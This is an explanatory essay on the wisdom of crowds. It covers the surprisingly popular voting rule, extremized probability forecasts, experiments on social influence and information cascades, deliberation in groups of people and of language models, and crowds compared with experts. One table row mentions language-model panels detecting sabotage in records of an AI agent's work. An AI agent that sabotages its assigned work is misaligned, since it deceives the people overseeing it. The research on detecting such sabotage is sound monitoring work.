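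Some critics think political questions have no correct answers, and conclude that jury theorems have no place in politics. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the theorems don't require a particular theory of morality. A standard that a society agreed on before the vote would be enough. They think the more common problem in politics is that the question is ambiguous. In a presidential election, one voter may be choosing the candidate who would best serve the public good, while another chooses the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. We can't say how often the majority is right until we decide which question it was answering.

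### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong even when some of its members know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule for finding the answer those members know without identifying them. The rule depends on cognitive diversity, because some people must have information that others lack.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is actually Harrisburg. The rule has three steps:

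1. Ask everyone to answer yes or no.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of the others will answer yes.
3. Compare the real percentage of yes votes with the average prediction. If it is lower than predicted, the answer is no. If it is higher, the answer is yes.

The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that was more popular than people expected, even if only a minority chose it. In the Philadelphia case, people who answered yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them. People who answered no knew about Harrisburg and expected to be outnumbered. Both groups predicted many yes votes. Fewer people voted yes than predicted, so the rule selects no, which is correct.

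Prelec and colleagues explain the reasoning with two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 20 voters in 21 say yes. In the other, the real one, it is not the capital and only two in three say yes. Voters know both proportions but not which world they live in. Before considering their own knowledge, they put the odds that Philadelphia is the capital at 7 to 5.

By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, a yes voter should be two-thirds sure of yes, and a no voter five-sixths sure of no. Each voter predicts the yes vote by weighting the two worlds accordingly. The yes voter's prediction is

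2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

and the no voter's is

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7.

Since two-thirds of the people are yes voters, the average prediction is 17/21, or 81 per cent. The actual yes vote is 67 per cent.

In this model, the answer that gets more votes than predicted must be correct. Each person's prediction is a mixture of the vote shares in two possible worlds, one where yes is true and one where it is false, so the average prediction lies between those shares. The actual vote matches the share in whichever world is real. Yes gets fewer votes in the world where it is false, so if its vote falls below the prediction, yes is false.

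Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They choose the model's numbers so that the votes and the voters' confidence are the same for both questions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
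| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The responses to the two questions differ only in the predictions, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

The theory assumes that voters know how opinion would divide in each world, which is far more than most people know about most questions. The rule can still work when they don't. If voters predict the result in the world they think more likely, the average prediction for Philadelphia rises to 86 per cent and the answer is still no. But voters who have no idea what others think may predict an even split. If half of each group did this, the average prediction would fall to 65 per cent, just below the real yes vote, and the rule would return the majority's wrong answer.

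Voters can also cheat by predicting a low vote for the option they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers.

### How the surprisingly popular rule has performed

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items. They asked three groups about state capitals and another about general knowledge. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated the prices of modern artworks. The rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48 per cent fewer on state capitals and 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge.

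Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and this happened with the expensive artworks. Expensive pieces are rare, so people who don't recognise an artwork sensibly guess that it is cheap. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10 per cent chance. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

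Some of these questions suited the rule especially well. Each question about state capitals named the state's most populous city, which tempts people into the same mistake as with Philadelphia. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose 80 questions so that right and wrong majorities would be equally common, and the majority in their pilot experiments had been wrong on 39. A rule that can overturn majorities can improve results more on such a set than on ordinary questions, where majorities are probably right more often. The improvement on general knowledge was still modest. Most people predicted nearly even votes on those questions, which left little room for a surprise.

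Later tests on forecasts have been less impressive. In 2018 Michael Lee and his colleagues Danileiko and Vi used the rule to predict the winners of 256 American football games, based on the picks of people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported 174 correct predictions, then found a coding error. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* gave a corrected total of 170, slightly worse than the same people's most common picks. The rule still did better than 69 of 94 media experts.

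The rule can go wrong when the difference between the actual and predicted votes is small. In one game, only 22 per cent of the participants picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction was that 20 per cent would. The rule therefore chose the Browns, against the 78 per cent majority, and the Browns lost. A difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance or careless predictions.

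In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) preregistered three further tests. They used quizzes to identify people who knew the subject, and compared the results with forecasts from the statistical website FiveThirtyEight.

| Events | Crowd | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
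| 216 football games | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Students with high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 American elections in 2018 | All the online participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 American elections in 2018 | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 110 American elections in 2018 | People with high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
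| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

When the crowd knew the subject, the rule made about 5 per cent fewer errors than majority voting, counting the high scorers from the football and election tests and everyone from the basketball test. That is much less than the 21 per cent in the original tests, and small enough to be due to chance. But tests of this size can easily miss a real advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues where the rule was better, a study with 50 questions and 30 voters produced a statistically significant advantage only 40 per cent of the time.

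The difference between facts and forecasts may explain much of the decline. Some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows who will win next Sunday's game. A well-informed minority may have better reasons for its pick, but those reasons are rarely decisive.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), which extends the method to rankings of several options, describes the original rule as certain to find the correct answer as the crowd grows, even when experts are in the minority. Prelec and colleagues guarantee only that the rule finds the answer best supported by the voters' evidence, and they accept that this answer can be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. The rule can therefore recover knowledge that a majority vote hides, but it does not remove the limit that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe.

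### Why averaged probabilities are too timid

People can also state the probability of an event instead of voting on whether it will happen. The simple average of their probabilities is often too close to 50 per cent. For example, events that a crowd gives an average probability of 80 per cent may happen 90 per cent of the time.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues that average forecasts tend to be too close to 50 per cent partly because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. If the right forecast is 95 per cent, a forecaster can be 30 points too low but at most 5 points too high. Random errors therefore pull the average, but not the median, towards the middle.

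The other part comes from what each forecaster doesn't know. If two people who each have a different clue both say 80 per cent, the combined forecast should usually be higher, but their average is still 80 per cent. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, object that weighted averages don't pool the forecasters' information, because an average can never be more confident than the most confident forecast.

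The usual remedy is to push the average towards 0 or 1, which researchers call extremizing. A common method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and raises the result to a power. Satopää et al. (2014) derived a rule of this type from a logistic regression. If two forecasters both say 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, a power of 1 leaves the combined forecast at 80 per cent, while a power of 2 raises it to odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

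| Power | Combined odds | Probability | What it assumes about two forecasters who started from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | They have the same evidence |
| 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 89% | Their evidence partly overlaps |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | Their evidence is entirely separate |

The right power therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. The amount of shared information was also the difficulty with Stinson and colleagues' ratings of general-knowledge claims. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, accepts that the method has worked well on geopolitical questions, but warns that the power is an extra number for researchers to choose and that the value that best fits past questions may not suit new ones.

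The forecasters' starting point also matters. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the adjustment should be away from the prior probability, the estimate before anyone considers their own evidence, and not towards the nearer end of the scale. Suppose an event happens in 10 per cent of similar cases, and two forecasters with separate evidence both raise their estimates to 20 per cent. Each forecaster's evidence has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Using both pieces of evidence multiplies the original odds by 2.25 twice, which gives a probability of 36 per cent. Pushing 20 per cent towards the nearer end by squaring its odds would give about 6 per cent.

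Sometimes the average needs to be less extreme, which can happen when the forecasters are overconfident and mostly rely on the same evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines this possibility. Making the simple average of Douven's 15 language models more extreme would probably also have made it worse, since it was no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

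### How much a better rule can add

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared many ways of combining probabilities on three data sets. Most of the methods beat the simple mean and the median, but most performed very similarly to each other.

A larger comparison gives less reason to expect one rule to work best in every field. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, invited 129 research teams to submit rules for combining forecasts, then tested all 516 on the predictions of 1,182 people over six months. The forecasts concerned economics, politics, climate and sport. The gains over the mean and median were largest in politics and climate. Rules that did well in those two fields tended to keep doing well, but this was less true in economics and sport.

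The teams were too optimistic about their own rules and everyone else's. They also expected various features of the rules to predict accuracy, but almost none did so consistently. The main exception was using past results, typically to measure forecasters' earlier errors or to train a model, and this helped only in politics and climate. König-Kersting and colleagues reported every submission, including the failures, so their results are a better guide to how well an untested rule will work than a paper that introduces one successful rule.

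## What happens when members see or discuss each other's answers

When people see each other's answers and are free to change their own, the answers usually move closer together. As they do, the collective estimate may move towards the truth, move away from it, or stay where it is.

Suppose the five people who guessed the weight of the 600-kilogram bullock learn that their mean guess is 630, and some of them then move their guesses halfway towards it.

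| | Mean | Crowd's squared error | Spread | Average individual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 630 | 900 | 2,630 | 3,530 |
| Everyone moves halfway | 630 | 900 | 658 | 1,558 |
| Only Eva moves halfway | 620 | 400 | 1,030 | 1,430 |
| Everyone except Eva moves halfway | 640 | 1,600 | 2,058 | 3,658 |

The spread falls in all three cases. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the mean doesn't change. If only Eva moves, the mean improves, because her guess was the worst. If everyone except Eva moves, the mean gets worse, and so do the individual guesses, on average.

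### The Zurich experiment

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered there in 2006 (198) and how long the border with Italy is (734 kilometres).

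In each session, the researchers varied what the students could see between estimates:

- for two questions, nothing about anyone else's estimates
- for two questions, the mean of all twelve estimates from the round before
- for two questions, a chart of everyone's estimates in every earlier round, with the latest figures.

The students sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth and smaller sums for estimates within 20 or 40 per cent, but nothing for agreeing with the others.

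The first estimates were extremely skewed. Their mean for the number of assaults was 135,051, but the true figure was 9,272. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean as the collective estimate and measured both its error and the spread of the estimates on a logarithmic scale.

When the students could see other people's estimates, the spread fell sharply, but the error of the collective estimate did not fall significantly. In the control condition, neither changed much.

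The researchers also measured how close the truth was to the middle of the twelve estimates. The score is 6 if the truth lies between the sixth and seventh estimates when ranked by size, and 0 if it lies outside the range of all twelve. Seeing other people's estimates lowered the score by about one point. This follows largely from the first result, since estimates that converge on a wrong value leave the truth nearer the edge of their range or outside it. But it matters to anyone who asks a panel of advisers for figures and assumes the truth lies between the highest and the lowest.

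The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates. Their confidence rose substantially more when they had seen the others' estimates than when they had not. This is the most distinctively psychological of the findings, because it doesn't follow from arithmetic.

A few students treated the exercise as a game, like the cranks Galton had worried about. The researchers removed four estimates that seemed to be jokes, including absurdly large numbers typed in to see how far the group's mean would rise.

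### Farrell's reply

The same data look more favourable for the individual students. Farrell (2011) reanalysed the data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* and found that seeing other people's estimates made the students' own more accurate, which also earned them more money.

Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, written with the other three members of the Zurich team, accepted this and pointed out that the diversity prediction theorem implies it. If we apply the theorem before and after people revise their estimates, and subtract one equation from the other, we get

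change in average individual error = change in crowd's error + change in spread

where the errors are squared. If the crowd's error stays the same and the spread falls, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. This is what happened when all five people moved halfway towards 630.

Rauhut argued in defence that individual gains can go together with "collective tunnel vision". A decision-maker who consults a team may not know that the experts have already seen each other's figures. Their opinions may still look diverse, and the decision-maker may trust the range of their answers as much as if they had answered separately.

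Both sides were right about the data. The students' own answers became more accurate after they saw each other's estimates, so they had good reason to look, and some of their extra confidence was justified. But the exchange did not measurably improve the collective estimate, and it removed some of the information about uncertainty contained in the original spread of answers.

Later research suggests that the gain to individuals is common. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) reanalysed 2,236 group answers from six experiments, including the one in Zurich. The spread of estimates fell in 90 per cent of them. When members had equal numbers of connections or talked freely, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose mean became less accurate.

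People who were usually accurate benefited too. Pilgrim and Becker show why an expert can benefit if he or she does not defer too much. Suppose an expert's unbiased estimates have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, and the average of everyone else's has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. The expert does best by giving 80 per cent of the weight to his or her own estimate, which lowers the standard deviation to about 9. Any weight between 60 and 100 per cent is better than ignoring the crowd, but a lower weight is worse.

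### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether exchanging estimates could make their mean more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40. In the decentralised groups, every member had the same number of connections, while in the centralised groups one member had far more than the rest. Control groups received no information about others' answers.

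The tasks included estimating the calories in a photographed plate of food. Each person gave three estimates. Participants outside the control groups saw the average of their connections' estimates before giving their second and third. The researchers paid $2.50 for an exact final answer and smaller amounts for less accurate ones.

The mean became more accurate in the decentralised groups. In the centralised groups, it was as likely to get worse as to get better.

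Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, explains the difference with a model from the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person's new estimate is

α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average estimate of connections

where α is the person's self-weight. Someone with an α of 1 never moves, and someone with an α of 0 simply adopts the neighbours' average.

If everyone has the same number of connections and self-weight is unrelated to accuracy, the group should converge on roughly its original mean. But if accurate people have higher self-weights, they move less, and the others move towards them. The mean then moves towards the truth, as it did when only Eva gave way. Becker expected this pattern because more confident people tend to be more accurate.

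Doctors have shown the same pattern. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, clinicians exchanged diagnostic assessments in networks where everyone had equal standing, and the less accurate clinicians revised theirs more.

Exchanging estimates can also improve the median when the weight people give their own estimates is unrelated to their accuracy. In skewed distributions like those in Zurich, the median is often below both the mean and the truth. If everyone moves towards the mean, the median rises and usually gets closer to the truth. Becker argues that this should have happened in Zurich too, but that the experiment, which had only 24 groups' answers in each condition, was too small to detect it.

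A central member can undo these advantages. In an extreme hypothetical network of 40 people, 39 see only the estimate of one central person, who sees the average of theirs. The 39 are exactly right on average, but the central person is 100 kilograms too high, so the mean of all 40 is 2.5 kilograms too high. If everyone then moves halfway towards the figure they see, the mean becomes 50 kilograms too high. If all 40 had seen the overall mean instead, the error would have stayed at 2.5 kilograms.

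The central person might instead have moved a biased group's estimate closer to the truth. A centralised group's accuracy therefore depends on one person's error, which the other 39 can no longer cancel out.

But equal influence is not always better. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The Zurich students' estimates of Switzerland's population density suggest why. The correct answer was 184 people per square kilometre, while their median first estimate was 130 and their mean was 2,644. A group that converged on that mean would have done much worse than one that copied a typical member.

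### When people answer one after another

In Zurich, everyone gave a first estimate before seeing anyone else's. People who answer publicly in turn may never reveal what they privately thought.

Suppose people in a line must each say in turn whether a bullock weighs more than 600 kilograms. Each has an independent private clue that is right two times in three. Each person hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

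1. The first person's clue indicates "more", so the first person says "more".
2. The second person's clue also indicates "more", so the second person agrees. If it had indicated "less", the evidence would have been balanced. We can assume that people follow their own clue in that case.
3. The third person's clue indicates "less". The first two answers imply two clues for "more", which make the odds 4 to 1 in favour. The third clue halves this to 2 to 1, so the third person should still say "more".
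4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "more" whatever the clue was, and so learns nothing from that answer. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also says "more", as does everyone afterwards.

This is an information cascade. Everyone reasons correctly, but after the second person no more private information reaches the group.

The first two clues are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9. If they differ, the process starts again with the next two people. Cascades are therefore wrong one time in five, however long the line. A thousand people answering in turn are right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a secret ballot of five. A secret ballot of a thousand would almost never be wrong. Most people in the line still do better than they would alone, because their own clues are right only 67 per cent of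 the time.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a game like this in a laboratory in 1997, with coloured balls drawn from hidden urns as the clues. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early answers gave later players good reason to follow them.

Early choices can also steer later ones in much larger crowds. Lorenz and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts using an artificial music market. Once visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, almost any song of average quality could become a hit. Since there is no correct answer to which song is best, the experiment does not show that early choices make a crowd less accurate.

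Real people may also place too much trust in a cascade. Someone who hears six people say "more" may count six pieces of evidence, when only the first two answers contained any. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) describes the general danger that evidence becomes inflated as it passes from person to person, because hearsay looks like first-hand information.

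### Small groups that agree on an answer

In 2018 the neuroscientist Joaquín Navajas and four colleagues reported an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people. They first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. Then, in groups of five, they discussed some of the questions and tried to agree on an answer to each. Finally, each person gave revised individual answers.

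The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual first answers. Even the average from only four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of separate answers.

This gain can't have come from averaging alone. If each group had agreed on the mean of its members' guesses, the average of the four groups' answers would have equalled the average of the 20 members' guesses. A sample of 20 should also have been less accurate than the large crowd, because chance errors cancel almost entirely across thousands of people. Most of the large crowd's remaining error must have been shared bias, so the discussions must have reduced that bias.

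They could have done so in at least two ways. A group may discard a wild guess that would have distorted its mean, which requires no new knowledge. Members may also share facts and arguments. Someone who has no idea how tall the Eiffel Tower is might remember how it compares with a building whose height another member knows. If the gain came from discarding wild guesses, a better aggregation rule, such as the median, could recover much of it without any discussion, but not if it came from shared facts and arguments.

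The arrangement also limited the damage from convergence, because people influenced only the members of their own group and one group's mistake could not spread through the whole audience. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports that later experiments have repeated the result in several settings.

### Conversations between language models

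Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues applied the same procedure to three small, inexpensive language models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI. In the first test, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs, with the true number ranging from 38 to 589. One copy of each model then joined a simulated chat room, where the three exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number. Each model then gave a new private estimate.

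| Estimate | Average squared error (logarithmic scale) | Typical factor by which it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model, before the conversation | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the group's three first estimates | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| The group's agreed answer | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model, after the conversation | 0.159 | 2.5 |

The conversation produced better estimates than averaging did, although the models remained poor at the task. Showing them each other's first estimates without a conversation also helped, but less.

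Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then formed groups of three identical members, which is impossible with people. For each of the three models, the answer that three copies agreed on was no more accurate than the average of their separate answers. The researchers found the same when the models rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They conclude that the benefit of conversation depends on diversity. By this they mean differences between models from different companies, which is closest to cognitive diversity.

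But the best single model, Gemini, beat the mixed groups when it discussed the jars with copies of itself. The discussion had added nothing, so the plain average of Gemini's separate estimates beat them too. Most of the other tests had similar results.

| Task | Mixed groups compared with averaging | Best single model compared with mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Counting disks in 14 photographs | Better | Gemini better |
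| Rating 100 conference papers | Better | Claude better |
| Detecting sabotage in 25 records of an AI agent's work | Better (19 of 25 cases) | Claude ahead, but possibly by chance |
| Forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup | Better (31 of 44 cases) | Gemini better |

The researchers argue that mixed groups are still the sensible choice, because the best model differed between tasks and nobody could have identified it in advance. Gemini was best at two of the tasks and worst at detecting sabotage. The argument is reasonable for a new kind of question, but for a familiar one, such as counting disks, testing the models on a few earlier photographs with known answers would probably have shown which was best.

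The importance of diversity is also less certain than the results for identical copies suggest. In a mixed group, the weaker models can improve the agreed answer by moving towards the strongest model's answer. Three copies of one model have no stronger member. Mixed groups might therefore do better because their members differ in accuracy, rather than because they approach the problem in different ways. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to test groups of different models that are equally good at the task.

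Discussion can also move a group toward the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models read a debate and discuss which side was right. In panels of identical models, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a wrong minority adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models. But no method of combining judges, including discussion in these mixed panels, significantly improved the models' accuracy.

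### New evidence or only new numbers

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes much of the conflict between these studies to the assumption that communication either always helps or always harms. The bullock example shows why that assumption fails even when people exchange only numbers, since the same mean of 630 can improve or worsen the collective estimate depending on who responds to it.

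When members see each other's numbers but not the reasons for them, the collective estimate can improve only by giving some people's first answers more weight than others'. Someone who refuses to change their answer reveals confidence that the first answer did not express, and the group benefits if confident people are usually more accurate. This was enough to improve the mean in the decentralised groups that Becker and colleagues studied. The same process makes the group's estimate worse if the most stubborn or best-connected person is badly wrong.

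Discussion can also spread evidence that only some members had. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this with three copies of one language model, forecasting the answers to 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. For each question, the researchers gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The copies made their forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

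| Version | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Documents divided, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Documents divided, exchange of forecasts only | 0.211 |
| Documents divided, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| Every copy has all the documents, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.193 |

Exchanging forecasts helped only when they came with reasons. The best score came from a favourable run, however. Over three runs, the average score improved from 0.208 without an exchange to 0.189 with one, and scores with an exchange varied by about 0.009 between runs. The difference between the last two rows could therefore be due to chance. Leaving out the reasons had a larger effect, which is less likely to be due to chance.

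These copies gained from discussion, unlike the identical copies in the jar experiment. The obvious difference is that each had read something the others had not, while the copies in the jar experiment had all seen the same photograph. A group of identical members can therefore benefit from discussion if they start with different evidence. But the benefit seems to run out. When Li and colleagues added another round of discussion, the score worsened from 0.178 to 0.196, which they attribute to the copies converging after they had shared most of their information.

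## When crowds beat experts, and when they do not

A crowd can beat one kind of expert and lose to another on the same question, depending on how we choose the expert. We can choose by credentials, such as a job, a degree or a reputation; by past accuracy, if we have a record of earlier answers; or by hindsight, picking whoever turned out to be closest.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) illustrates how much the choice matters with the *Wall Street Journal*'s six-monthly survey of about 50 economists, all experts by credentials. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005, which made him the expert by past accuracy at the start of 2006. His next forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

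The average of a large crowd's guesses rarely beats the best individual guess, because with enough guesses one will be almost exactly right. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the mean forecast beat every individual economist in less than 2 per cent of contests. But nobody could have known beforehand which economists would do best, so this is no reason to ignore the mean.

A crowd can also consist of experts. If Perry-Coste was right about Plymouth, most of Galton's competitors worked with cattle.

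### The condition for one expert to win

An expert's expected squared error is the square of the expert's own bias plus the variance of the expert's errors. The formula for the expected error of a mean gives the crowd's side of the comparison. The expert does better on average if

expert's bias² + expert's variance < B² + V/n + ((n − 1)/n) × C

where B is the crowd's shared bias, V the average variance of its members' errors, C their average covariance and n the number of members. As the crowd grows, the right-hand side approaches B² + C. An expert whose squared error is below that figure will beat a crowd of any size, as long as new members resemble the old ones. The diversity that helps the crowd here is uncorrelated errors, which keep C small.

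Suppose 100 people at a cattle show judge an ox of a familiar breed. Each person's errors have a standard deviation of 60 lb, any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.05, and the crowd has a shared bias of 5 lb. The expected squared error of the mean is

25 + 36 + 178 = 239.

An unbiased expert whose estimates have a standard deviation of 25 lb has an expected squared error of 625. The expert is more than twice as accurate as a typical member of the crowd but less accurate than the crowd's mean estimate.

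Now suppose the ox belongs to an unfamiliar breed that carries less meat than its outline suggests, and the shared bias rises to 40 lb. The crowd's figure becomes

1,600 + 36 + 178 = 1,814.

If the expert knows this breed, their figure is still 625 and they easily beat the crowd. The crowd loses to this expert whenever its shared bias is more than about 20 lb.

| Typical error | Familiar breed | Unfamiliar breed |
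|---|---|---|
| One member | 60.2 lb | 72.1 lb |
| Mean of 100 members | 15.5 lb | 42.6 lb |
| Expert | 25.0 lb | 25.0 lb |
| Average of the expert and the crowd's mean | 14.7 lb | 24.7 lb |

The last row assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the crowd's. Averaging the two is then slightly better than either alone in both cases, so it is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which case applies. But if the crowd's bias were 60 lb, the average would have a typical error of 33 lb, and the expert alone would be better.

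### Experts by credentials

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political experts in the 1980s. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), he noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what it meant to call them experts. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected their forecasts for about two decades. For a typical question, the experts gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as no change, an increase or a decrease.

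Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. On average, the experts were no more accurate than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field. Style of thinking mattered more, and forecasters who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

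This study mainly compared individual experts with each other and with simple rules. It shows that credentials are a poor guide to accuracy in long-range political forecasting. People often cite it in favour of crowds, but it doesn't show that a crowd of people without credentials would have done well.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested this more directly in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They asked 208 academic experts, as well as students and online workers, to predict the results of 15 versions of an experiment on how hard online workers would try at a dull task. The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. A summary on Slate Star Codex Abridged gives the errors for individuals.

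| Forecaster | Average error (points scored at the task) |
|---|---|
| One professor | 169 |
| One PhD student | 171 |
| One undergraduate | 187 |
| One MBA student | 198 |
| One online worker | 271 |
| Random guessing | about 416 |
| Average of five undergraduates | 115 |

Professors were only slightly better than undergraduates, and averaging five undergraduates' judgements gave a much larger improvement. On ranking alone, the professors were no better at putting the 15 versions in the right order.

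The undergraduates' errors were partly shared. If they had been independent and unbiased, averaging five forecasts would have reduced the error by about 55 per cent instead of 39 per cent. The comparison was also uneven, because it set five undergraduates against one professor. Someone who can reach five professors should average their forecasts too.

### Whether anyone keeps beating the crowd

Surowiecki accepts that a few members usually beat the group, but says they will be different people each time. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested this on 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subjects. The subjects included dog breeds, calorie counts, logic puzzles and the chances of political events. They recruited 1,707 people online, and more than 100 answered each question without seeing anyone else's answer. The crowd's answer was the median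 for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others.

They ranked the crowd among its members, first on each question and then by total performance in each subject.

| | Numerical questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members the crowd beat on a single question | 66% | 60% |
| Share of members the crowd beat over a whole subject | 86% | 87% |

The crowd was rarely brilliant or terrible on any single question. Even the best individuals sometimes made large mistakes, so the crowd rose in the rankings as the number of questions grew.

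Part of the rise in the multiple-choice column comes from the scoring. If 60 per cent of people get a question right and the crowd does too, the crowd ties with them for first place and scores 70 per cent instead of 100. Such ties matter less over 20 questions, and they are much rarer with numerical answers, where the rise was nearly as large.

The crowd beat more of its members over a whole subject than on the average question, but the gain was smaller when some people were consistently good at the subject. For shop prices, the crowd beat 62 per cent of members on the average question and about 94 per cent over the whole subject. For the populations of countries, it also beat 62 per cent on the average question, but only about 75 per cent over the whole subject. Few people were consistently good at prices, while some knew a lot about populations and kept beating the crowd.

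Surowiecki's claim is therefore about right for prices but wrong for populations. A short test would identify people worth listening to about populations, but on prices it would mostly pick out lucky guessers. All the participants were ordinary online workers, so the study doesn't compare crowds with credentialed experts.

### Football bettors with the same wrong idea

In American football, bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which they expect the stronger team to win. A bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than the spread. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, followed fans who bet more than $20,000 over a season. The researchers had altered the spreads to put the favourites at a disadvantage, so a wise crowd should have preferred the underdogs.

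A University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), reports that a crowd of football bettors picked favourites in 89 per cent of its predictions, even though the spreads were too high. Warning the bettors about the spreads reduced this only to 83 per cent. The bias also grew during the season. The researchers suggest that bettors credited their intuition when they won and found other explanations when they lost.

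When fans estimated how many points one team would win by, instead of betting for or against a spread, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans seem to have known enough to predict well, but the betting question led them to think about who would win and neglect the margin.

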